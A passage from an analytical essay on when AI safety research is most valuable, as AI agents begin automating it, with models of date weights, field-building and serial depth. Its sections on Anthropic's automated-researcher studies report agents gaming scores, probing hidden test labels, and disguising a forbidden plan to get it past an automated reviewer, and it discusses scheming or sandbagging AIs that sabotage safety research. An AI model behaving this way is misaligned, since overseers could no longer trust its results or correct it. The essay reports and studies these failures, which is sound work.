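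AI systems also have to take up the research. Nikola Jurkovic argues that the leaders of AI companies will decide what their systems work on, or will leave it to systems they trust, so a research direction they don't respect will probably make little progress. On that view, researchers should spend some time now making their work credible. John Wentworth replies that no company has kept a lead for long and that the best models are for sale, so outsiders can direct AI systems to do research themselves. Others doubt that this will last. Companies have far more computing power than outsiders, and may stop selling models that are too useful for cyberattacks. If AI progress speeds up, even a 90-day delay in access to new models could leave outsiders far behind.

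### Making AI research trustworthy

The first step of the argument, that AI systems will do most safety research, requires more than capable systems. Carlsmith, writing in April 2025, considers what it would take to get an "alignment MVP" (short for minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which would itself be able to do the research, and is probably much easier. Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of success, but sees several ways to fail:

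- The AI systems could be scheming, and deliberately sabotage the research or hold back their best work.
- Systems with no such plans could still produce research that looks good and isn't, because people can't evaluate it well enough to train or correct them.
- Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback.
- People might not put in the effort, money and computing power that automation needs, or might not leave themselves enough time to use it.

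Early human research supplies examples and trains experts, and some of it develops methods for checking AI systems and their work. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can test by experiment, because science has a good record of evaluating such work. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because often people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else.

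Carlsmith doubts that an alignment MVP needs major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He expects that it mainly needs much more of the experimental work people already do, which current AI systems can help with. If so, early research is less of a precondition for building one.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful about checking. They ask what could go wrong even when the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The systems also share training data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

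Suppose ten AI-written papers each find that the next model is safe, and each finding is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same untested assumption, they may count as only one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same mistake of treating related results as independent. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error, but here a company might release a dangerous system first.

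A simple extension of the additive model shows how valuable it is to prevent this. Let q be the chance that people can trust AI research in time to use it. If they can, total effort is H + A, and otherwise it is only H. One more research-year on ordinary safety problems is then worth

q/(H + A) + (1 − q)/H.

With q = 50% and the same H and A as before, this is 0.55/H, a loss of a little under half, much as in Ord's 50–50 example. Raising q by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × ln(275,000/25,000) = 0.024, or about 1,100 research-years of ordinary work. With ten times as much AI labour, it would be worth about 2,300 research-years. In this model, AI labour lowers the value of research on ordinary problems but raises the value of research on whether people can trust AI systems. The estimate is conservative because it assumes that people who can't trust AI research will ignore it, whereas Bowkis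 and colleagues fear that they will believe it.

This kind of research and the half-finished theories that Nesov wants to pass on both have to be ready by the time AI systems take over the work, which may be years before anyone builds a superintelligence.

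## How much safety research AI systems can already do

AI agents already get better results than experienced researchers on some safety problems. The clear cases so far are all problems where results can be scored automatically. An early example is *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), which describes an agent that, with very little human help, retrains language models to reduce failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two larger studies from Anthropic followed in April and August.

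### A weak model teaches a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the aim is to train the stronger model to outperform its teacher anyway. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

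(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the performance of the same student trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the score is 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing findings and code through a forum. They could send their predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. They reached 0.97 after a total of 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

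The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two researchers, who were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' time. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, their time would have cost $16,800. So the agents got a much better score for about the same money. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the unlimited scoring also let the agents tune their methods to the test data.

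Some of the agents' ideas were unusual. One method checked whether training examples that the strong model treated as similar had the same label, because a label that differs from those of similar examples is more likely to be wrong. It combined this with three other signals, trained on the better half of the data and scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. If this were true of safety research in general, a few people could direct a very large amount of AI labour.

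The agents also did better when each started with a different vague suggestion from a human, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the researchers' score. More detailed guidance, such as a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, slowed them down.

### Gaming the score

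The agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In a math version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

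Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks, so the 0.97 doesn't depend on them. But the task had a single numerical score, and its designers had tried hard to make it resistant to cheating, whereas most safety research has neither advantage.

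The agents' methods also transferred unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but it had scored only 0.78 in the original experiment, according to the technical account. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the stronger model's preferences was too crude. One failed attempt with a lower-scoring method is weak evidence that the others would fail too. Still, nobody has shown that any of the April results help with a model that people use.

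Anthropic describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" and doesn't claim that its models are general-purpose alignment researchers. It suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

### Fixing failures that already have tests

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested agents on a wider range of safety problems. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small language model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

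Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on, plus one they never saw. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance it closed, averaged so that a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they didn't let the agents train the model on answers from a stronger one.

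The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also reduced all ten failures on the unseen benchmark and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

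On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic. The conditions also favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better.

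The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. But five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not much less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, whereas April's $22 also included the computing power for training.

### Did the agents need human ideas?

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human-written idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Different starting points had helped a lot in April, but those were vague suggestions, while the human ideas here were complete proposals. The April agents did worse when they were given specific ideas.

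The result doesn't show that the agents could do without human research, because both groups began by reading the published literature. In a test on sycophancy, removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap that the agents closed from 29% to 21%, although this compares only two runs. About sycophancy, 98% of the methods that agents proposed were variations on one published technique. The researcher who invented that technique a few years ago made all those runs more productive, but a researcher who proposes another variation today adds very little because agents already produce so many.

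Agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, they resubmitted the same method to see if random variation would give it a higher score. In others, they wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most attempts because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal them, and warns that this may not be true of future models.

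The most important part of the study for crunch time is a smaller experiment in which a weaker model created training data for a stronger one. The weaker model was Claude Sonnet 5, and the stronger was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's data had about 2,400 examples, far fewer than published training methods use.

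This doesn't show that an AI system can replace nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training. The early version had already learned from some alignment data, and the full training covers much more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement lasts through further training on other tasks. And people had to know about each failure before they could build a test for it.

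The study's title changed to reflect these limits. The first version, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

### AI research in general

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures:

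| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August–October) |

These are AI research tasks in general, and many have nothing to do with safety. The trend also reflects which tasks researchers chose to delegate, since as people learn what agents are good at, they will give them more suitable tasks.

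The 25% figure is surprising if you expect coding to become easy before everything else. The rule of thumb that coding time halves every year may therefore be too optimistic for a safety project that needs complicated infrastructure.

The time agents save also depends on how long their work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the person has to redo every failed task from scratch, a 23% success rate saves 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.19 hours per task. Doubling the success rate to 46% saves 0.88 hours, more than four times as much. But if checking takes two hours, as it easily could for a conceptual argument, delegating at a 46% success rate wastes 0.62 hours per task.

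OpenAI's mathematics results in October show that a sudden increase in output can require a lot of checking. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The company revised another 14 that day.

These agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, twice the cost of eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. OpenAI also moved more people into safety and alignment, where the workweeks it counted rose 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area it tracked. The company attributes the increase to new hires, staff who changed fields and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so it is weak evidence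 about whether agents make human safety researchers more valuable.

At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude itself.

Agents do much worse when the task is open-ended. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes this as an unresolved bottleneck, though it may not prevent AI from speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If the model is less capable at this work, safety research will take longer to automate. If it is holding back, that is one of the ways Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research could fail.

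### Which areas will AI speed up first?

The online forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful). It estimates the order in which AI will make research in these areas ten times faster, but not the dates.

The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers for areas that AI should speed up more easily. The two most important are how clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how far progress depends on labour, which AI can supply, rather than computing power. Each has a weight of 2.5. The other factors are whether the work needs engineering more than new insights (1.5), the length of its tasks (1.0), how much AI companies want to automate it (0.5), the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage it (0.4) and the amount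 of available data (0.2). The final scores are weighted averages:

| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Generating and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Later stages of training | 6.21 |
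| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for initial training | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

The ratings combine the forecaster's own judgements with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster spent about a week on the question and is very uncertain about the weights. The forecaster also warns that a large advance in AI might speed up every area almost at once. The method doesn't account for how easily researchers can divide the work among many agents or where people would remain a bottleneck, and it assumes that advanced AI will develop from today's language models.

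Feedback quality accounts for nearly all of the difference between the averages. Safety areas average 3.4 on this factor, while capabilities areas average 7.5. Without this advantage, capabilities research's overall average would drop to about 5.3, almost the same as safety's.

One reader of the forecast argued that something like this may happen. To improve an AI system that already does well on week-long tasks, capabilities researchers have to run it on tasks of that length or find a quicker substitute. But many safety questions can still be studied with tasks that take minutes or hours. Safety researchers could never run the most natural long test anyway, which is to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does. The reader first presented this as an argument about task length, then reclassified it as one about feedback quality.

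The reader pointed out some exceptions to the argument. Researchers who make models cheaper to run don't have to measure new abilities, and those who improve initial training can measure how well a model predicts text. Safety research may also lose its advantage. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment much longer than the 30-minute runs in their study. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

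Anthropic's April experiment shows that an area's score can hide large differences within it. Agents made rapid progress on weak-to-strong supervision, even though it belongs to scalable oversight, which has the second-lowest score of the ten areas. They did so after researchers had set up one version of the problem so that progress could be measured as a number. The forecaster recommends deliberately doing the same across safety research.

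Alignment theory could divide in a similar way. Its low score comes from ratings of 1.38 for feedback and 1.50 for insight. A computer can check the proof of a precisely stated theorem, so work on proofs can have very good feedback. If the feedback rating rose to 9.12, the same as for training efficiency, alignment theory's score would rise from 4.04 to 6.29, third of the ten areas. It would still be as hard as before to check which theorems would make an AI system safer.

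Another reader suggested adding a factor for whether quantity can make up for quality. A thousand mediocre ideas for improving initial training are probably useless, but a thousand mediocre attempts to hide malicious code can help researchers who design control methods, even if each would fool only an amateur. AI control may therefore be easier to speed up than its score suggests.

### Using new models for safety first

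If capabilities research speeds up before safety research does, AI companies could compensate by giving safety researchers earlier access to new models. One forecaster proposes that companies use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, and that they commit a fixed share of computing power to automated safety research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will experiment with a shorter wait of 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

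Agents can do a useful amount of work in two weeks. The April experiment took five days, and Sonnet 5 needed 60 hours to align the early version of Opus 4.8. But the agents can start at once only if people have already prepared the problems, tests and software. A safety team that spends the first ten days designing a benchmark will have four days left to use it. Preparation is therefore worth more before the model arrives.

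The wait is short compared with the delay the forecaster worries about. In the pessimistic scenario, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't do the same for safety research until 2032. Even if a company released four frontier models a year internally, its 14-day waits over those two years would total only 112 days. Capabilities researchers could also keep using the previous model during each wait.

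### Different date weights for different research

Human research is losing value fastest where a test already exists and the remaining work is to find a training method that scores better on it. Tuning known methods and monitoring training runs are losing value almost as fast. AI agents already do much of this work, and anyone doing it in 2028 will probably compete with much better agents than those of 2026.

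A small change to the earlier three-deadline example shows the effect on date weights. In the previous section, AI systems did the same amount of research before every deadline, as they might if nearly all of it happened in crunch time. But agents are doing some research already, so a later deadline leaves time for far more of it. Suppose that on one kind of research they do the equivalent of 10,000 research-years by the end of 2028, 250,000 by the end of 2033 and 2.5 million by the end of 2043, and that their work simply adds to what people do. With the same invented probabilities and human totals as before:

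| Kind of research | Value of a research-year in 2027 | Weight in 2030 | Weight in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can't do it | 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Agents can do it | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A year of human research in 2027 is worth about a third as much if it goes to work that AI agents can do as if it goes to work they can't. A year spent on work that agents can do is worth 92% less in 2030 than in 2027, because that work matters mainly if AI arrives by the end of 2028. A funder who wants people to do it should pay for it now rather than train undergraduates to do it in the 2030s.

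The studies show no sign yet that people are becoming less valuable for choosing which failures to look for, building tests that agents can't game, or judging whether a good score means that a model is safer. In both Anthropic studies, people chose the problem and defined success. More AI labour may even make this work more valuable, since agents can put thousands of cheap hours to good use on each good new test. The same seems true of formalisation in alignment theory.

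This may not last until the 2030s. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that would automatically turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. They also suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have. If these projects succeed, part of the work of finding and measuring failures would move to the second row of the table.

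## Early work that increases later work

So far, a research-year has counted only for the results it produces. It can also change how much other people achieve afterwards. If work done today adds the equivalent of x(t) research-years to what others do in year t, its full value is

value of its own results + sum of w(t) × x(t),

where the sum covers every year before the deadline. For most research the second part is small, but for someone who trains researchers it is nearly everything.

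Ord's 2014 essay describes four ways early work can gain value. Early work can correct a field's course, make lasting improvements to people and organisations, bring in more people, or begin a sequence of steps that must happen in order.

### Direction, skills and numbers

Changing research direction is worth more the sooner it happens, because each year of delay means another year of work in the wrong direction. Suppose 100 researchers are developing a method that doesn't work, and they would need two years to find out. If one person spends a year comparing it with simple alternatives, the others can switch topics a year early. If the switch makes each researcher's work that year worth 0.1 research-years more, the comparison adds about 10 research-years in year 1, or 8 at the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount. A smaller example is Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with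 linear probes, after which the team gave its own autoencoder research a lower priority.

People who set a research direction early can also choose the wrong one. MIRI changed direction to search for an alternative to gradient descent, and this was its largest focus for several years before it called the search a failure.

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean a lasting gain in ability that takes little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Gaining these early leaves more time to use them. Suppose a safety researcher spends three months learning to run large experiments and is 10% more productive in every later year. Without discounting, the researcher makes up the three months after two and a half years of work. At a 20% discount, this takes about five years, so a researcher with a deadline in year 4 would not make up the time.

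Organisations can improve too, and Ord thinks making them less likely to collapse is particularly important. If a group of 20 researchers has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, halving that chance saves an average of one research-year in the first year alone, assuming the researchers would leave the field if the group collapsed.

Growing the field has the largest potential return. People who join can recruit others, and Ord expected this to expand the field by 10% a year or more until the people who are easiest to reach had joined. He guessed that an hour of early movement-building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of later work. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

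The amount of later work that an hour of early work can produce depends heavily on how far away the deadline is. For one hour to lead to a hundred over 30 years, its effect has to grow by about 17% a year. At that rate, one hour leads to only about five hours over ten years and about two over five years.

Recent figures from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, allow a rough check of Ord's guess. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people about AI safety since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, which is equivalent to adding nearly 100 careers. BlueDot has seven staff, so if the team has always been that size, it has used about 35 staff-years and added about three careers per staff-year. If each career lasts 35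 years, three careers come to about a hundred years of work, which matches Ord's guess. If AI arrives in five years, they come to about 15 years of work.

These numbers are probably too high. The 10% is an assumption, many of the jobs aren't in research, and 80,000 Hours has a stake in the result because it counts its own career advice as field-building. Nearly 1,000 people is also close to the September 2025 count of 1,100 for the entire field, so either that count was much too low or 80,000 Hours defines a safety job more broadly.

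### One year of training

A single researcher who considers training a newcomer faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose the researcher gives up year 0 to do it, and the newcomer then does research of half the researcher's quality in years 2 to 6. At a 20% discount the training returns

0.5 × (0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ + 0.8⁶) = 1.08 research-years

for the one given up. If nothing after year 3 counts, only the first two terms are left, and the return is 0.58.

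Even in the favourable case, training a newcomer is only slightly better than doing the research directly. It is worse if the discount rate is above about 22%, if the newcomer's work is less than 46% as good as the researcher's, or if there is more than a 7% chance that the newcomer would have done the same research anyway.

The payoff lag matters as much as the deadline. The next table shows the return if the newcomer starts research sooner or later and then continues until the deadline:

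| Last year that counts | Starts in year 1 | Starts in year 2 | Starts in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.48 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| No deadline | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.02 |

A newcomer who needs four years of preparation barely makes up for the trainer's time, even over an endless career. An undergraduate who needs eight years would make up for at most 0.84 of that time, even if their research were as good as the trainer's. Every figure in the table would be higher if one person could train several newcomers at once, and would double with two.

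Some training leads to safety work quickly. MATS reports that, of the scholars in a 2024 extension of its programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. These scholars had already finished the main programme, so the five months do not cover all of their training.

Combining a 20% discount with a fixed cut-off may count the risk of an early deadline twice. The earlier example with three possible deadlines avoids this. Suppose the researcher gives up 2027 to train a newcomer, who then works from 2029 to 2033. If the deadline is the end of 2028, the training achieves nothing. There is a 70% chance that the deadline is 2033 or 2043, in which case the training yields 2.5 research-years. Counting only the risk that the work comes too late, the expected return is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 research-years, well above the one research-year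 given up.

With diminishing returns, however, each year from 2029 to 2033 has a weight of 0.35, and the total is 0.87. Training is then the worse choice, because the research the trainer gave up would have mattered most in the case where the newcomer is too late. If the training were one year shorter, so that the newcomer could start in 2028 and still work for five years, the total would be 1.20 and training would be the better choice.

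The growth that Ord describes requires newcomers to train others in turn. Suppose the first newcomer spends year 2 training someone else, who does half-quality research in years 4 to 8. At a 20% discount, this raises the total return from 1.08 to 1.44. But if nothing after year 3 counts, it lowers the return from 0.58 to 0.26, because the newcomer gives up one of only two useful years.

New researchers often can't train others that soon. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality suffers. The organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, when the newcomer in the example would be working. AI agents already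 help experienced engineers more than junior ones, who often accept bad code. It is therefore safer to train a newcomer to choose good questions and judge results than to run other people's experiments.

### When more people can't save time

Serial depth, the last of Ord's four effects, concerns work that has to happen in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If a research problem has S years of steps that must follow one another, and P research-years of other work that n people can share, the time needed is

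S + P/n.

With S = 4 and P = 1,000, a field of 100 people needs 14 years to finish the work and a field of 1,000 needs 5. The work takes at least 4 years no matter how many people join. If the field waits until three years before the deadline to start, it will fail even with unlimited money.

The best-known evidence that adding people can't always substitute for time comes from software. Brooks' law, as quoted in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), holds that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The usual explanation is that larger teams spend more effort on coordination. The paper describes a study of 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 contributors, in which the average contribution per developer fell as teams grew.

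Other studies of similar data found that output grew in proportion to team size, or even faster. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2022) investigated the reasons for this disagreement using what they believe is the largest curated set of GitHub projects for the purpose. They found that productivity per developer fell with team size on every measure. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their main analysis with four different tools and found a negative correlation each time.

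This is good evidence that large teams are less efficient, but weak evidence for a minimum time S. If a team four times as large produces twice as much, each person is half as productive, but the project still finishes in half the time. Most of these studies also count contributions to a code base, which may be a poor measure of progress on a hard research question. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of the other effects. The business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most, which would hardly matter to someone planning for 2040.

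Some alignment researchers expect much longer sequences. In one researcher's toy model, making an AGI safe takes 1,000 research-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if it also gets all 900 years of parallel work done.

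On this view, observing how existing models behave is the easiest work to divide among people, and finding the right concepts is the hardest, because a field may have to train a generation on flawed ideas before someone young enough to question them finds better ones. The researcher also reports failing to get several leading alignment thinkers to speed up a single line of work. New people with strong ideas tended to start their own directions instead, and good assistants might make one of these thinkers twice as fast.

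The evidence for this is personal experience and examples from the history of mathematics and physics, such as general relativity. Supporters could have chosen those examples because they fit. One reader replied that pursuing independent directions still helps if a few of them are far better than the rest. In a simulation, the quality of the best direction rose roughly in proportion to the number tried. In that case, adding people would make success more likely, but the successful direction would still take a minimum amount of time.

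Serial depth favours an early start most strongly when the sequence is only a little shorter than the time that remains. A sequence of S years has the same effect on the date weight as a payoff lag of S years. If the deadline is certain to be 26 years away, a 25-year sequence has to begin within a year, and starting any later has a weight of zero. The case for urgency can be much weaker when the deadline is uncertain. Ord's 2026 forecast gives about a 39% chance that AI takes more than 25 years and a 36% chance that it takes more than 30. Counting only the risk of finishing too late, starting the sequence in five years therefore has a weight of 0.36/0.39, or about 0.9, relative to starting now. The research will probably be too late even if it starts now, and a five-year delay makes that only slightly more likely.

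### Fast AI researchers

AI systems could remove some of the constraint by thinking faster. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. An ordinary AI company in their comparison has 4,000 staff, and they assume that having 50 times as many workers would by itself only about triple output. Their best guess is that the imagined company would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as the ordinary one, so most of the gain would come from the researchers' speed and ability rather than their number.

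An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as people would need six months for a sequence of work that would take them 25 years of thinking. But if five of those 25 years are spent waiting for experiments that can't run any faster, the total is 5 + 20/50 = 5.4 years. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that some waiting will remain because training runs consist partly of computations that depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each experiment.

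Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, adds that the AI researchers would have to coordinate. They should be better at this than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share their records. But copies that think alike may duplicate each other's work, as Anthropic's agents did in April when they all settled on similar ideas. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, after which further research would have to raise the limits. People have barely studied how fast those limits can rise. One way to find out would be to give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and see when extra agents stop helping.

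Conceptual research involves relatively little waiting for experiments, so fast AI thinkers could help most with the work that is the bottleneck according to the alignment argument. This assumes that they are good at conceptual research, which is still in doubt, and that people don't have to understand each step before the next begins. If people spend three months checking each of four successive stages, the checking alone takes a year, however fast the AI systems are. Early human work on concepts can shorten the checking, because people will then have less to learn during crunch time.

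So a funder has some reason to start long conceptual projects now, but less than the 25-year figure suggests. The case for starting now is strongest for the steps people must take before they can trust AI systems to do the rest.

### The 2014 advice in hindsight

Ord recommended spending more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later decades. Money, influence and committed people can go to whatever problem turns out to matter, so building them up early depends less on predicting which problem that will be. Ord thought it plausible that these three kinds of work were worth ten times as much in 2014 as the same labour later, while research on specific risks was worth less than a tenth as much.

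The advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord's current median of 2038 is 24 years after the 2014 essay, so his expected date has hardly moved. In a July 2026 interview, he still told Wiblin (2026) that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. The main change, on his forecast, is that 12 of the 24 years have passed. The decade of building ended in 2024, and anyone who followed the advice literally would by now have moved towards specific research.

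For people who expect transformative AI between 2027 and 2030, the advice was based on an arrival date at least ten years too late. An hour of movement-building in 2014, growing at the 17% a year that turns one hour into a hundred over 30 years, would become only 7 to 12 hours by then. That is still a good return, but no longer obviously better than research that nobody else was doing.

Ord has also changed how he weighs direct work against longer projects. In *Broad Timelines* he argues that safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which raises the value of direct work today. In some cases he thinks this neglect matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late. But he also thinks people working on transformative AI underrate projects that take five years or more, such as founding research fields and training students.

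80,000 Hours estimates that the AI safety field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, more than 60% named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. Language models also attracted a lot of interest in those years, and the survey can't show how many respondents would have entered the field without those projects.

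In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, featured the Ord essay again, with a poll asking whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the past decade at the expense of research. One reader leaned towards yes, because the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand and had several times moved people out of projects that were growing well. But this reader was hesitant to criticise a marked success with much confidence. Another suggested copying the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third said only that their answer reflected a view that people with short AI timelines had too much influence on the discussion. Three replies are too few to settle the question, which was about effective altruism as a whole and not AI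 safety alone.

A 2014 reply identified a problem with the choice itself, which is that a movement needs something to build around. People who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, but those who only talk about research attract people who like to talk. Ord had already conceded part of this, writing in the essay that a movement would be extremely difficult to maintain if its work stayed too abstract for long.

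Later experience supports the reply. Over four years, MATS paired 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, and the fellows co-authored over 150 papers. The mentors could teach research because they or their colleagues had already done some. 80,000 Hours thinks many researchers should move into field-building, but it also notes that an academic can spend most of their time on research and still train dozens of students.

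The current shortages suggest that research and the field's growth still depend on each other. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Many people want training, but the field has too few experienced researchers to supervise them. A promising junior researcher could become a supervisor by spending the next two years on research. Spending that time recruiting more juniors would instead increase the number of people who need supervision.

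## Which arrival date to work towards

A junior researcher who decides to spend the next two years on research still has to pick a topic, and the best topic depends partly on when AI arrives. For example, testing safeguards for next year's models makes more sense if AI arrives early, while developing methods to align a kind of AI that nobody has built yet makes more sense if AI arrives late.

To compare such topics, the researcher can multiply the probability of each arrival date by what the work would achieve if AI arrived then. Leverage is the second factor:

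value of aiming at a scenario = probability × leverage.

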